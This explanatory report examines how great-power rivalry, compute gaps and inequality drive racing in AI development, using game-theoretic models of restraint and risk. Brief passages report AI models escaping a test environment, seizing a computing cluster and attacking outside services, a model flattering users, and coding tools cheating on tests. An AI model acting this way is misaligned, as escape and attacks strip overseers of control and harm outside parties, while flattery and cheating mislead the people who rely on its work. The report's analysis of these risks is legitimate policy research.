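# How great-power rivalry and economic inequality shape incentives for racing in AI development

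## What an AI race is and who takes part in it

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states develop artificial intelligence faster, and with less precaution, than they would if their rivals held back. The main competitors are American and Chinese. They compete to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI and greatly exceed human ability in almost every domain.

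Under this definition, a company is racing only if it would build more slowly without competitors. Rapid progress alone therefore does not prove that a race is under way; one also needs evidence of what developers would do if others slowed down. Many writers use the word more loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no shared definition and cites an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

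### Speed against safety

Before releasing a model, a company usually lets outside specialists test it for dangerous abilities and faults. Each week of testing delays income and gives rivals more time. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and a contributor to the RAND collection, examined how long companies allow for this testing. By 2025, the documents companies published alongside new models described external tests lasting from a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months.

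Brundage concedes that testing had matured, so it could take less time without getting worse. But he argues that companies should then have fixed more of the known faults before release, and they kept releasing products with such faults. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and widely available coding tools cheated on programming problems. This evidence is suggestive at best, since Brundage gives examples but no count of such faults. The companies' written policies are better evidence. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated that they might relax their safeguards if others did so, which comes close to the definition of racing.

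Companies can also cut back on safety by moving staff and computing power to other work. IFP, a Washington think tank, warned in 2026 that competitive pressure could draw investment towards new capabilities and away from systems for monitoring and controlling models. An incident in July 2026 showed that such systems are already needed. Several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, though IFP does not attribute the incident to haste.

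Speed and safety need not always conflict. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how Anthropic, the company he leads, tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. By September 2026 he had decided that this was not enough and called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in the RAND collection. She argues that a long, opaque approach to AGI leaves states guessing at one another's strength, while a quicker and more open one could prevent miscalculation. However, her argument concerns war between states and gives little reason to expect fewer accidents with the systems themselves.

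### Three races under one name

Companies race one another for customers, revenue and market share. A company's closest rival is often in the same country. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Foreign competitors still put pressure on American companies, partly through lower prices. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked above Anthropic's recent flagship Opus 4.8 in one comparison of text models and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

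When governments back their own companies, the prize becomes a national lead at the frontier and perhaps AGI itself. Brundage expects Washington to help American companies with security, subsidies and faster construction of data centres. Washington also hinders foreign competitors, notably through export controls on chips. A rule that slows a domestic company starts to look like a concession to the other country. But IFP wants the United States to extend its lead partly to gain time to manage the risks.

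States also compete directly, for military advantage and economic strength. Neither goal necessarily requires reaching AGI first. Much of the economic contest is about diffusion, or how widely factories, hospitals and offices use AI. In written testimony for a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to strengthen manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and are not pursuing AGI as a goal. China's military and security agencies also want the technology for defence and attack. If Chan is right, the US and Chinese governments are partly pursuing different goals.

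The prize affects how much caution a competitor will give up. A company chasing market share may gain a good deal from releasing a month early. A ministry that wants AI in hospitals has more use for a reliable model than for the newest one. In an extreme case, Brundage warns, a state that expects a rival to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike first. The remedies also depend on who is competing. An American law could restrain every company in the United States without changing the competition with China.

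### Compute and the leading developers

All of these competitors need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A developer with little compute struggles to run experiments, train larger models and serve many users, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains. More efficient methods can make up part of the shortfall. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. But a richer competitor can often adopt such methods once they become known and apply them to more chips.

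Compute is expensive and slow to install, which keeps the field small. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Those figures leave out state money, so they overstate the difference in total resources. Even a well-funded newcomer would need months to build a data centre. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, and 12 months as the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre.

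OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead AI development in the United States. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and ByteDance (Doubao).

Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves. Once AI systems can do research, a country with more chips can have more AI researchers running experiments at once, and it can add workers to its economy or armed forces when the systems can do ordinary jobs.

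### How far ahead the United States is

The better measurements put Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind American ones. Other recent claims run from two months to nine.

Finke uses a lead of about seven months, a figure from Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. Chinese models have trailed on this index by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

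Estimates of how far a model lags behind the frontier depend heavily on who picks the tests. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were not public. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, the lag was about two months. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out.

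Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with American models in July, scoring 158 on Epoch's index against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. But a week after its release, British and American government testers found it well behind in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

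Percentages are a less reliable guide. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% in March from Stanford, and gaps of 9% in May and 3% in the autumn from Bloomberg Intelligence. If these figures formed one series, the gap would have tripled and then shrunk again within months, so the two organisations probably measured different things. The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts China two to three months behind.

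The newest figure, by contrast, is a forecast that the gap could reach nine months, given on November 27, 2026, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). One reason the gap could grow is that Chinese companies have relied partly on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and American companies have become better at blocking it. Z.ai missed a planned November release partly because of this blocking, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad.

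In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. Even an exact figure for the current gap would not answer this, because it describes the gap only while the leader is moving at full speed. Some Chinese capability is homegrown and would keep growing, while the part derived from American models and chips would depend on how well American companies and officials protected them.

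### What coming first is worth

First-mover advantage is how much more a party gains by reaching a capability first than by reaching it second. Suppose two equally able companies are preparing similar products. The first to release its product will earn 10 and the other will earn 4, so the first-mover advantage is 6. If both test fully, each has an even chance of being first and can expect to earn 7.

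One of them considers skipping a month of tests. That would raise its chance of being first to three in four, and its expected earnings to 8.5. It would also add a 5% chance of an accident costing the company 20, an expected loss of 1. The shortcut brings in 1.5 and costs 1, so it pays. Now let the company that comes second earn 8 instead of 4. There is more money to be had overall, but the same shortcut brings in only 0.5 and no longer pays. With the rival's behaviour held fixed, the rule is:

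*added chance of being first × first-mover advantage > added chance of an accident × damage to the company itself*

If three-quarters of the damage falls on outsiders, the company's own expected loss drops to 0.25, and the company gains from taking the shortcut even when the advantage is small.

It is uncertain how large the advantage of being first is in AI. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in one set of coding tests within weeks of Fable's release, which suggests that a lead may not last long. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, an early leader could use its AI to extend its lead.

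A party may also care about relative gains, meaning how its gains compare with a rival's. Suppose states A and B each start with 5 points, and an agreement would raise A to 8 and B to 12. Both would gain, but A would fall 4 points behind. If A subtracts some weight *w* for every point by which it trails, the agreement is worth 8 − 4*w* to it, compared with 5 without one, so A refuses whenever *w* exceeds 0.75. If B gave A 2 of its points, both would have 10, and A would accept at any weight. States that fear each other militarily have reason to use a high *w*, because a rival can turn wealth into weapons.

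### Inequality between countries, firms and households

Unequal gains can block an agreement that would benefit everyone in it. "Inequality" covers several gaps, which affect a race in different ways.

Inequality between countries determines who can race. Most governments lack the compute to build frontier AI and can only buy it, borrow it or do without. Slowing their own development would do little to slow the leaders, though they may have much to gain from an agreement that gives them access. They can also undermine an agreement. Finke considers a country outside an agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up with the members.

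The gap between firms affects how cautious each one is. A company far ahead can spend another month on tests, while a follower may see a shortcut as its only chance. Concentration in the industry makes it easier to bring the relevant companies together for talks, but it is also dangerous. IFP describes how a leading company might use AI to speed up its research and keep the strongest models for internal use, gaining economic power that outsiders could not match.

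Households do not develop AI themselves, but they can influence the race through politics. People who expect AI to raise their incomes may support rapid development, while those who expect to lose their jobs may demand that it stop. IFP fears that a backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. The distribution of gains within a country can therefore lead its government to either speed up or restrict AI development.

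In September 2026, the United States and China were still racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Why do they hurry when they can see the danger, and what would let them stop?

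## Why rivals race when both would prefer restraint

Two governments can agree that an AI race is dangerous and wish that neither had joined it, yet still race, because each controls only its own speed. A government that slows down alone gives its rival a better chance of coming first, and it still suffers if the rival's system causes a disaster.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when rivals are stuck in a race they would both prefer to avoid and when they can leave it. Much depends on how the first-mover advantage compares with the damage that racing does.

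### The prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by three researchers at RAND, presents the simplest model. In it, exactly one of two countries will build AGI. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI receives A, and the other receives B, the gain from using AGI its rival has built. The first-mover advantage is therefore A − B.

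If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one races, the other's chance drops to *x*, which is between zero and one half. Racing also causes harm, C, which stands for misuse, war between great powers or loss of control over the system. Both countries suffer C in full if either races, and C is no larger if both do.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and C is 3, and take the extreme case in which a country that races alone is certain to win (*x* = 0). If both hold back, each expects half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. If only one races, it gets 10 − 3 = 7 and its rival gets 2 − 3 = −1. If both race, each expects 6 − 3 = 3.

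Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 3 instead of −1 if the rival races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries therefore race and get 3 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had held back. A promise of restraint does not solve the problem, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it expected the other to keep its word.

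### The trust game

Now raise C to 5 and leave everything else alone.

| What one country receives | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 3 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | −1 | −3 |

Racing alone now yields 5, which is less than the 6 from joint restraint. A country that is sure of its rival's restraint will therefore hold back too. But if it expects the rival to race, it will also race, since racing would yield 1 and holding back would yield −3. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable because neither country can do better by changing course alone. This is a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

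The dividing line between the two games is easy to find. Joint restraint pays (A + B)/2 and racing alone pays A − C, so restraint can hold when

*C > (A − B)/2*

The threshold of 4 in the example assumes that a country racing against a careful rival is certain to win. If racing only improves its chances, restraint is possible when C > (½ − *x*)(A − B), where *x* is the careful country's chance of still coming first. If that chance is a quarter, the threshold falls to 2, and C = 3 is enough. Governments may therefore hold back because they doubt that cutting corners gains much speed, as well as because they fear the consequences.

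But a high C never gives a country reason to hold back alone, because once its rival races, the country bears C whether or not it races too. Racing raises its chance of coming first from *x* to one half, which is worth (½ − *x*)(A − B). This assumes that a second racer does no further damage. If one racer did 3 units of damage to each country and two racers did 8, a country would get −2 when both raced and −1 when it held back alone. Each country would then want to race only if the other did not, as in the game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption of a fixed cost among their model's limitations.

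How much trust does restraint require? Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the trust game, holding back is the better bet when

*q > (½ − x)(A − B)/C*

When C is 5, a country must be more than 80% sure that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself, whereas 20% is enough when C is 20. A moderate danger therefore makes diplomacy difficult, because the countries have a reason to cooperate but each must be nearly certain that the other will.

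Concern about relative gains, by contrast, makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose each country subtracts half a point from its payoff for every point by which it trails its rival. Coming second is then worth 2 − 4 = −2, and the threshold rises from 4 to 6. A cost of 5 now falls below the threshold, so the trust game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Companies that leave part of the damage to outsiders also undercount C, which can put them below the threshold. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar problem in the wider economy: a firm can profit from using AI systems whose work nobody has properly checked, while society bears the risk.

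This argument assumes that both sides prefer joint restraint. The RAND model builds in that preference, since joint racing always carries a penalty C and brings no benefit of its own. But speed can have benefits, such as earlier income or earlier medicines, and the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) allows for them. Two players who always choose the safe option collect 59 points on average over the whole race. Two who always choose the unsafe option collect 68, multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risks do not wipe out their winnings. If the chance of ruin is below about 13%, both players do better when both choose the unsafe option, so there is no dilemma and an agreement to slow down would make them worse off.

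### Restraint over several rounds

Governments can change their minds during the years it takes to develop AI, so Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the two countries choose again every round. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and both countries collect an interim return from the weaker AI they have built so far. If AGI does arrive, they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game and the game ends.

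Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps to it. Joint restraint is stable if

*((1 − p)/p) × [(½ − x)(A − B) − C] < interim return from joint restraint − interim return from racing alone*

With A at 10, B at 2, C at 3 and *x* at zero, the square bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, careful development must earn over 1 point more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 10%, an extra 0.12 is enough. Restraint is easier when AGI is likely to take longer, because the interim returns carry more weight. But in this example careful development must still earn more than racing, which is doubtful in a market where each week of testing delays income.

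Both countries can do better by agreeing to hold back and warning that, if either one races, both will race from then on. Suppose each country earns 1 point per round under joint restraint, 2 if it races alone and 0.5 if both race. With a 50% chance of AGI in each round, keeping to the agreement is worth 7 points in total and breaking it 6.25, so restraint holds. With an 80% chance, keeping to it is worth 6.25 and breaking it about 6.6, because the country that cheats will probably have reached AGI before any punishment begins.

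Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when AGI seems close, which is also when many people would most want it. And the threat works only if each country can find out that the other has started to race.

### Giving up safety a little at a time

Developers can also shave safety by degrees, one skipped test after another. The first formal model of an AI race describes this slide. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. (A journal version followed in 2016.)

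Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions.

A team that wins without causing a disaster receives 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If another team succeeds, a losing team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At *e* = 1, the two are equally bad. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmity above 1, the attitude behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

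Consider teams that know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but the team itself suffers from that addition only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at

*s = μ/(en)*

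The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. Neither team wants the resulting 50% chance of disaster, but neither can improve its prospects by being more careful alone.

If each team knows only its own capability, the formula becomes *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the greatest risks. If all capabilities are public, only the best team's lead over the second, Δ, matters. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety level Δ below the leader's level *s*. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to it, and losing would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4.

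Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following risks of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Having fewer teams also reduces it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, extra teams make the race safer because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. In every row, the risk is higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing about them, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors.

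Nobody has measured μ or *e*, and the model assumes that enough precautions can remove all danger, so these percentages are not forecasts of real accidents. Bova and colleagues also point out that a disaster in this model hurts all firms equally. The model is useful mainly for showing how a series of small, individually sensible cuts in precautions can lead to a result that every team regrets.

### A choice between racing and pausing

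*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argues more hopefully that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In its model, a leader and a follower each either race or pause.

A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose K if a catastrophe happens, unlike RAND's C, which applies whenever anyone races. A state that pauses never causes a catastrophe, while one that races and wins causes one 15% of the time. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability. The last variable, σ, measures technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a given lead in capability improves a state's chances of winning.

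Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes, which they call worlds:

- **Preemption.** Both states race, because they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust.** Each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause, because a catastrophe would be so bad that the race is not worth winning.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it.

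The formulas in their appendix give the boundaries between these outcomes. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). The states preempt if K is below about 1.6, are in the trust game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. A safe defeat is worth 0 here, so a K of 1.6 means that a catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

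Subversion can occur only when there is a capability gap between the two states. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability and K is 2, the leader is confident enough to pause even if the follower does not. The follower accepts the danger of racing because it can raise its chance of victory from 12% to 38%.

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. If that advantage, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states enter the trust game at a K of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because neither state can count on winning by sprinting.

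### How much depends on the 15%

Roussel and colleagues based their 15% figure on expert surveys, but no survey produced it directly. They cite typical forecasts of about 5% for human extinction, a finding that between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad, and an older survey's estimate of a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. These forecasts concern advanced AI in general, but the model requires an estimate of how much riskier it is to race than to pause.

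Changing the figure moves the boundaries considerably. The next table gives the values of K above which one of two equal states holds back, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. In the published model a riskier race is also faster, so the last two columns keep the speed gain at 0.15 to separate the two effects.

| Risk from racing | Rival pauses | Rival races | Rival pauses, fixed speed gain | Rival races, fixed speed gain |
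|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

If racing carries a 5% risk and is just as fast, a catastrophe must be more than four times as bad before a pause can hold. The argument still survives a wide range of risks for anyone who considers human extinction vastly worse than defeat. Every figure in the table is low enough if K is 100, but none is if K is 0, as it is for an official who thinks defeat and catastrophe equally bad. The conclusion therefore depends even more on K than on the 15%.

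Roussel and colleagues offer evidence that people increasingly fear a loss of control, including open letters from researchers, the new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. This evidence shows widespread concern, but not how bad the leaders of the United States or China think a catastrophe would be compared with a rival's victory.

The assumption that each state has only two policies to choose from matters at least as much. Suppose K is 2 and both states pause, so that each expects a payoff of 0.50. If one of them races at a 15% risk, its expected payoff drops to 0.45, so it has no reason to race. But if it could accept only a 5% risk, for a proportionally smaller gain in speed, its expected payoff would rise to 0.53. The rival would respond by taking risks too, and the same formulas imply that the two would stop only when each was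 running a 40% risk of catastrophe and expected a payoff of −0.50.

K would have to be above 4, instead of 1.6, to rule out small cuts altogether. These small cuts are the slide that Armstrong and his co-authors described. The two models are closely related because a high K amounts to a low enmity, with *e* = W/(1 + K). Roussel and colleagues defend the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide, and suggest adding a middle option in later work. They may be right about treaties, since a ban on a whole class of development is easier to observe than a gradual decline in care. But the restraint in their model would be fragile if states could cheat a little without anyone noticing.

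The word "moratorium" also fits this model poorly. When both states pause, one of them still wins the race, safely, and enjoys the full prize, so the model supports careful development by both sides. A real ban would postpone the prize for everyone, and a state that badly wanted it would find a ban less attractive than these payoffs imply.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The argument starts by granting two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

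If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. If Chinese spies could steal the results, China could keep up and the United States would gain little. If they could not, an attack would become more tempting.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid the danger of war, none of them promising. China might not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The American project might stay secret, but that is hard for something that uses so much electricity and so many chips. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

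Winning the race would also be dangerous. A system able to defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, so the system would probably have to improve suddenly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even a well-controlled system would give the few people in charge of it an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

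Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 11%. They therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the 11% threshold depends on payoffs chosen only for illustration.

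One weakness in the case against racing is its reliance on the threat of war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but they doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear power over a programme that looked harmless. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly went to war, though players in an exercise risk nothing by attacking.

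The argument also applies only if AI gives a decisive advantage. If AI gave its first owner a large but limited lead, states would still have reason to race, but their rivals would have much less reason to start a war. Katzke and Futerman accept this limit. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed and want an agreement on superintelligence alone.

The most serious reply is that the rival may race whatever one does. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will then accept the 10% risk and build. In the RAND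 model's terms, racing is the best response to racing. An agreement would change the decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to below 10%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) address this reply in *Against racing to AGI*. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they doubt that coming first would bring lasting dominance when rivals could steal or sabotage the leader's work.

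On their revised numbers, racing and restraint are equally good against a rival that holds back, and racing is better against one that races. Their conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant choice is therefore true only in the narrow sense that racing isn't better in both cases. A state with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case is therefore much stronger where it does not rely on the payoff table. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, arguing instead that no such certainty exists and that a state's own behaviour affects what its rival does. A country that starts to race gives its rival a reason to follow, while one that holds back can still offer cooperation or threaten retaliation. A game in which both sides choose at the same moment cannot show this influence. If the influence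 is strong, the belief that a race is inevitable may cause one. The case for racing stands, however, if the rival has already decided what to do and the influence is therefore weak.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to move fast. He says a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would stand by while the United States pulled ahead, and then either accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. They add that Washington would have to choose to use its lead for safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest.

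### What the models leave out

The main values in these models do not come from data. A, B, C, W, K and enmity describe what decision-makers want and fear, and researchers either choose numbers for them or leave them unspecified. The models can show which beliefs lead to racing, but not which beliefs governments hold or whether those beliefs are correct.

They also give both sides the same stakes, an important omission for anyone interested in inequality. In the first example, A is 10 and C is 3. If one country is much better at using foreign AI, coming second might be worth 6 to it and only 2 to the other. The first country's threshold is then 2, which is below C, so it would hold back if its rival did. The other country's threshold is still 4, which is above C, so it races regardless, and the first must race as well. One country with little to gain from second place is enough to make both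 race. Transfers that raise that country's payoff from coming second (B) could help.

Each country in these models is also a single actor with a single aim. In reality, a president may want results before an election, and companies may press for speed because they would keep the profits but bear only part of the damage. A government might then race even though the country as a whole would be better off if both sides held back. Roussel and colleagues mention such contests within states but do not model them.

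Finally, the models assume that there is one finish line and that haste brings a country closer to it. Abraham and colleagues note that an early accident could turn the public against AI and slow the racer down, or that the second country might benefit so much from the first one's work that it would prefer to wait. The loser might also carry on after losing and build a dangerous system of its own, in which case a careful winner would not be enough to keep everyone safe.

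## How the size of a lead and knowledge of rivals change the incentive

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a larger lead makes the leader more careful when all capabilities are public. But the best-performing team always wins in that model, so a weaker team's recklessness never does any harm. In reality, a follower might deploy a dangerous system before the leader has finished a safe one.

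### When a follower gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine this danger in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper about two states competing over a risky technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level by chance in each period. It can deploy the technology at once or wait until it knows more. A state at level 2 can also choose a weaker version that it understands well, while a state at level 1 has only a version it barely understands. At level 3 the technology is safe. The payoff is 0 for victory, −1 for both states in a disaster, and −*e* for the loser when its rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity, as in the Armstrong model.

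A single attempt shows the follower's choice in simplified form. Suppose the leader will win safely if the follower waits. If the follower deploys now, it wins with probability *p* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. Otherwise the attempt fails and the leader still wins. Deploying pays if

*p × e > d × (1 − e)*

The left side is the gain from turning a defeat into a victory, and the right side is the loss from turning a defeat into a disaster. If *d* is 10%, a follower with a 30% chance of success will gamble once its enmity exceeds 0.25. With a 5% chance, its enmity must exceed 0.67.

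The full multi-period model has the same pattern. When enmity is low, both states wait for the safe technology. When enmity is moderate, or the follower's version is too weak to win, the follower waits until it has caught up, and the race becomes more dangerous only then. When enmity is high and the follower's version works reasonably well, the follower deploys straight away, and catching up would make it more careful. In one of the paper's examples, the follower's early attempt carries an 11% risk of disaster, but after catching up it could deploy an equally powerful version at a 1% risk.

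A lead discourages a follower that has no realistic chance of winning, but it can push one that could still win to take more risks. The leader may then take more risks too, hoping to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that falling behind tended to make players develop AI less safely, though players in a game have far less at stake than states do.

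Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could sometimes reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up, or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the follower gives up. They prefer reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a follower that renounces the dangerous technology. When the prize is large, whether the pact works depends on the size of the gap between the two.

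Safety research can backfire in this model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the states avoid deploying their most powerful versions when the risk of disaster from doing so is above about 20%. If research lowers that risk to 16%, both states deploy those versions at every stage, and the race as a whole becomes more dangerous. Further safety improvements then reduce the danger, because the states are already deploying their most powerful versions. This result depends on the states having a weaker, safer version they could deploy instead. It also describes the least dangerous equilibrium, so real rivals could do worse.

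### What a leader gains by slowing down

The states in that model choose when to deploy, but their knowledge grows at a fixed rate. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop and can change their speed at any time. Each speed ranges from 0, a complete pause, to 1, the fastest possible. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

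There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, both face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends their profits. The hazard depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

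If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace themselves by advancing with the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth of profits, and pacing can last only if the danger is at least as large:

*effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)*

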